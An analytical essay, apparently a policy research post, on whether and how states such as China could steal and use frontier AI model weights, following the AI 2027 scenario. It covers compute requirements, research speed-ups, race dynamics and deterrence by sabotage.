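The forecasters behind AI 2027 have graded their own predictions twice. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and found most of the other predictions on schedule. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. In the scenario, China steals the model 22 months after the scenario's publication. At the August pace, the theft would come between April and November 2027.

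They had also explained that 2027 was only the most likely single year for the big breakthroughs, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The scenario has been least accurate about China. The Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI companies or, as far as Lifland and colleagues could tell, made computing power an overriding priority. The scenario's numbers for China held up better. Lifland and colleagues still considered 12 percent a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, and one index showed Chinese models about four months behind. They suspected that the index understated the gap, because a four-month gap would have meant a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview by August, and there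 didn't seem to be one.

They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved an SL3 rating, since neither was secure against current AI agents, though the weights themselves might be better protected. This matches the other assessments of the two companies. In April, Senator Banks's office (2026) published a letter asking AI companies whether they could robustly protect their weights from Chinese attackers. At a hearing reported by Defense One (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies.

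AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the real leaders were within about two months of each other. This makes theft easier than in the scenario, because a thief who wants a model near the frontier has several targets and needs to steal from only the least secure. If each of three companies had an independent 70 percent chance of keeping its weights safe for a year, the chance that all three would succeed would be only 34 percent.

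### What a thief could run

A thief needs enough chips to hold the model in memory, so a larger model is harder to run. Dean expected frontier models to reach 8 terabytes by December 2026, at one byte per parameter. The main scenario puts Agent-2 at only about 3 terabytes two months later, so the group evidently didn't settle on one figure.

Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, has 80 gigabytes of memory. If a third of that stays free for the text the model is working on, each chip holds about 53 gigabytes of weights, and one copy of the 8,000-gigabyte model needs 150 chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, so 84 of them would be enough. The 3-terabyte version would need 57 H100s or 32 Ascend 950DTs.

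The 150 H100s would be a small installation, fitting in 19 ordinary servers. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, they would cost $4.5 million, less than half the maximum budget for a standard state operation on RAND's scale.

One copy can also work on many tasks at once. The 150 chips would together have 4 terabytes of free memory, enough for 100 tasks at 40 gigabytes each, so we assume 100 tasks per copy.

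The table compares four countries, using H100-equivalents, which count a chip by how many operations it can do per second.

| Country | AI computing power, in H100-equivalents | Copies on a tenth of it | Copies on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.6 million (estimate for the end of 2026) | About 3,100 | About 31,000 |
| Russia | 20,000 (assumed) | 13 | 133 |
| Iran | 2,000 (assumed) | 1 | 13 |
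| North Korea | 500 (assumed) | None | 3 |

The Chinese figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as reported in a Korean news story, 정 (2026), *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*. It extends the trend from before new American restrictions, so it may be somewhat high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up known and suspected chip purchases to get 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If the ministry measured at 16-bit precision, as seems likely, that is about 2.2 million H100s. These differences hardly matter here, because a tenth of even 1.8 million chips would run 1,200 copies.

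The other three figures are guesses, though there is some evidence that Russia's is small. A Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* found that imports of the chips needed for AI had fallen 84 percent from their pre-war level. The Nvidia A4000, a modest workstation card, was still the most widely used among Russian companies surveyed in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* reported that Russia once planned up to ten supercomputers by 2030 with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each, but that was an ambition. The guesses for Iran and North Korea rest on much less evidence and could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

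H100-equivalents also ignore memory, so they are a poor measure of how many copies of the model China could run. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which together count as only 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk considers a single H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. China could therefore probably run more copies than the table suggests.

But a careful thief couldn't use all of these chips. About 24 percent of China's computing power is in rented data centres abroad, in countries such as Malaysia. Foreign companies control those machines, so a spy agency would be foolish to put stolen weights on them. A new American rule also requires those companies to get a licence before renting a Chinese customer more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Smuggled chips, however, are already inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers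 had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### A few copies or a few thousand

One copy of the model could handle 100 hacking tasks at once, enough to run 12 attacks like the eight-agent one on Taiwan's government. On these assumptions, all four countries could run a copy, although North Korea would have to devote 30 percent of its chips to it or smuggle in 19 more servers. The third link of the claim therefore holds for nearly any well-resourced service that wants the model only to improve its hacking.

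Running a consumer product is much harder. ChinaTalk estimated in a companion article that all of China's AI use, from chatbots to video recommendations, requires about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock, with about 431,000 installed to cover peaks in demand. Russia has roughly a tenth of China's population, so the same level of service there would take about 43,000 H100-equivalents, twice the total assumed for the whole country, and Iran would fall even further short.

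Research takes even more computing power, because ideas have to be tested. In June 2027 the scenario's OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25 percent, about four times as much, for their experiments.

Of the four, only China could attempt this, and it would start well behind. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China's chips are also scattered, while the largest experiments work best with many chips in one place. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

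### When stolen weights speed up research

The stolen file doesn't include the training methods, and Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little about them beyond the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could try to learn more by asking the model about them. It's doubtful how well this would work, since developers have good reason to keep such documents out of the training data.

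In the scenario, Chinese spies had been collecting OpenBrain's methods for years before China stole the weights, and China needed both. Methods also take up far less space than weights. Dean compares one kilobyte of important ideas with 2 terabytes of weights and calls the ratio about a million, but those figures give a ratio of two billion.

A company that lacks the methods can still skip the most expensive step by training the stolen model further, as DeepCent did, instead of starting from scratch. But its team would lack the tacit knowledge behind the original.

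A stolen model helps less when the thief has fewer chips for experiments. Suppose a project takes five weeks of programming and five weeks of experiments, and a stolen model makes the programming five times faster. The project would take six weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of 67 percent. A thief with half as many chips would need ten weeks for the experiments, so the same model would cut the project from 15 weeks to 11, a speed-up of 36 percent.

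It also depends on how good the thief's own models are. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain was doubling every five months. This estimate is very uncertain. A study by the research organisation METR found a speed-up of only 4 to 20 percent, though METR thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about fourfold. On Kokotajlo's figures, programmers at a Chinese company with models four months behind would already be about 1.6 times as fast as without AI, so stealing the best American model would make them only about 27 percent faster.

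If the trend continues, stolen weights would be worth more in 2028 than in 2026. By about May 2028, the best models would make programmers 20 times faster, while models four months behind would make them about 12 times faster. A thief four months behind who stole the best model would therefore raise its programming speed by almost 70 percent. This is why Chinese leaders in the scenario were tempted to wait.

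Stolen weights speed up research most for a state that already has a serious AI programme and plenty of chips. Among the states usually accused of wanting to steal American models, only China had both in 2026. For Russia, Iran or North Korea, a stolen model would be useful mainly for espionage.

### Would easy theft slow the race?

Some people think better security could make the AI race more dangerous. They argue that if a country's rivals can steal its best model, its lead won't last, so it has less reason to rush. The rivals also have less reason to rush, because they have less to fear from losing.

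Suppose, for example, that a government values winning the race at 10 and losing it at −10, a difference of 20. Racing has a downside of 10, including the risk of an accident with a badly tested model, so the government races. If theft lets the loser catch up most of the way, winning might be worth only 4 and losing −4. The difference is then 8, which is less than the downside of 10, so racing is no longer worthwhile.

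The argument is sound, but its numbers are probably wrong. In *AI 2027*, China still advances at half the leader's pace after the theft because it has fewer chips. If that leaves the stakes at 7 and 7, or 14 in all, the government should still race. The argument also requires the winner to expect beforehand that its weights will leak, and few companies or governments expect theft. Companies also have a reason to hurry because they compete with each other for customers, and a secret copy in Beijing doesn't take any of those customers away.

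Theft could also speed up the race. In the scenario, the theft makes both governments more hostile and more willing to spend. A developer has a strong reason to finish its next model quickly if it knows a rival has the current one.

The opposite argument is that a secure lead gives the leader time to be careful. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that strong export controls and very strong protection of weights might keep the United States ahead. Washington could then control frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while, without an agreement with China. Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. However, the company would profit from the policies it recommends, and a leader with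 time to spare may use it to get further ahead. If the weights leak, the leader largely loses the choice between caution and speed, because slowing its own development would no longer slow development by whoever stole them.

Easy theft would probably reduce the rewards of racing a little and the benefit of stopping much more, so it is a poor way to prevent a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rivals could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead would disrupt the rival's project, first through covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Because each side knows the other could do this, neither makes an all-out attempt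 to gain such a lead. They thought the great powers were already in roughly this position, since AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They also wanted states to protect model weights from theft by terrorists.

In *AI 2027*, the idea mostly fails. The United States launches its cyberattacks after the theft, and they do little harm. Dean estimates that American sabotage would slow DeepCent's research by 3 percent in April 2027, 10 percent in August, and 40 percent only in December, when American AI has become far better at hacking. Chinese sabotage never slows OpenBrain by more than 5 percent. In Dean's poll of ten people, the typical answer was that the United States would need about a 23-fold advantage in AI hacking to extend its lead by one month in three months of cyberwar. A government determined to win would be unlikely to give up over a threat of that size.

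These are guesses by a few people, and they cover only cyberattacks. Data centres are big, use as much power as a city and are hard to hide, so missiles would destroy them where cyberattacks failed. But an attack on another nuclear power's territory could start a war, so the threat is hard to believe until the danger is extreme. That point is also hard to identify, because AI research, unlike a missile launch, speeds up gradually and inside a company. Two governments could disagree for months about whether one of them had crossed the line.

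Better security can weaken this kind of deterrence. China's spies at OpenBrain could steal its secrets, but they also told Beijing how far the company had got. Removing them protects the weights but leaves China unsure of OpenBrain's progress, and a government that is unsure may attack too early. Scher and Thiergart propose instead that each side let the other verify what it is doing, for example by allowing inspectors into data centres to count the chips. They think this could work for many agreements but would need years of development and a great deal of political will.

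If a state stole model weights, the threat of sabotage would be most useful against a research programme, because that use needs the most chips and has to run in large, visible data centres that an enemy can attack. A hacking unit with one stolen model needs only 19 servers, which would fit in the basement of a government building.
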